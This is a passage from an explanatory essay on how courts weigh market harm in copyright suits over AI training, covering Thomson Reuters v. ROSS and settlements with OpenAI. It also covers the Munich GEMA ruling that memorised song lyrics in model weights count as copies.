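American courts have partly avoided the problem by counting lost fees only in markets that already exist or are likely to develop. In 1994 a federal appeals court ruled against the oil company Texaco, whose scientists had photocopied journal articles. The court counted the publishers' lost fees partly because companies could already buy photocopying licenses from a central body.

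Judges have disagreed about whether AI training has such a market. Alsup thought that even if one developed, copyright law wouldn't entitle authors to its income. Chhabria rejected the argument about lost fees as circular. The trial judge in the ROSS case, however, counted harm to a potential market for AI training data. *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)* (2025), a critical commentary on the law professor Matthew Sag's website, notes that market harm, the fourth fair use factor, carried substantial weight in the decision.

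Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* reports that, on appeal, Thomson Reuters cited ROSS's payments to LegalEase as evidence of a market. ROSS replied that there was no market to harm because nobody else had used headnotes to train AI. The payments show that ROSS was willing to pay for training material. But LegalEase was selling newly written memos, and their price isn't necessarily what a buyer would pay for the headnotes behind them.

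Mills quotes the appeals court as finding that a market for licensing headnotes as AI training text "is rapidly developing", and says the court noted that Thomson Reuters already trained its own AI products on them. Mills also wrongly says that the same court affirmed the *Bartz* decision, so the article's account of the law should be read with some caution. If the quotation is accurate, the appeals court agreed with the trial judge on this point, although the harm to Westlaw itself would probably have been enough to decide the factor.

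If other courts accept this reasoning, publishers' existing licences will help other rights holders in court, and model builders may have to pay for archives they had planned to use for free. Prices would then rise even though no one had found the archives more useful.

Lawsuits and licences already affect one another. Tobitt reports that the Brazilian newspaper *Folha* settled its case against OpenAI by signing an agreement with the company. Kelly expects OpenAI to settle with the *Times* before it goes public, since investors would want to know how much the case could cost. A large payment would therefore be weak evidence of how much the *Times*'s articles had contributed.

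### Nine German songs

European Union law lets companies copy works they can lawfully access in order to analyse text and data, unless the owner has reserved that right. It has no general fair use test, so the dispute in European courts is about whether this exception covers every step of training a generative model.

GEMA, the German collecting society for composers, lyricists and music publishers, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. ChatGPT had reproduced much of the lyrics in response to simple requests. In November 2025 the regional court in Munich ruled that OpenAI's models had memorised the songs and that their weights therefore contained copies. The court held that the copyright exception for analysing data did not cover those copies, so OpenAI was liable for them and for the lyrics in ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI could still appeal.

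A week earlier, Justice Joanna Smith had found in London that Stable Diffusion's weights did not store Getty's photographs. The two cases differed in evidence as well as law, because GEMA could show recognisable lyrics in the model's output, while Getty had no comparable proof that the weights contained its pictures. A model is most likely to memorise a text that appears many times in its training data, so the Munich court's approach mainly helps the owners of famous works. A little-known songwriter may have contributed as much to the model's general ability to write German but have no reproduced lyrics to present as evidence.

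A famous song can therefore carry a high legal price while contributing little to the model. Its lyrics are on hundreds of websites, and without the song the model would still have plenty of German verse to learn from. OpenAI could also reduce its risk without a licence by removing repeated lyrics before training or blocking them in answers, though blocking would not remove a copy from the weights.

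In September 2024, GEMA had asked AI companies for 30% of their net income from generative music services and other products that use its members' work, with a guaranteed minimum. That is more than 20 times the share of OpenAI's 2024 revenue that News Corp receives, partly because GEMA represents a whole repertoire and News Corp only one company's journalism. But 30% is an asking price, and the Munich court did not endorse it. The court ruled on nine songs that OpenAI's models could reproduce, while GEMA wants payment for millions of works, most of which the models cannot reproduce.
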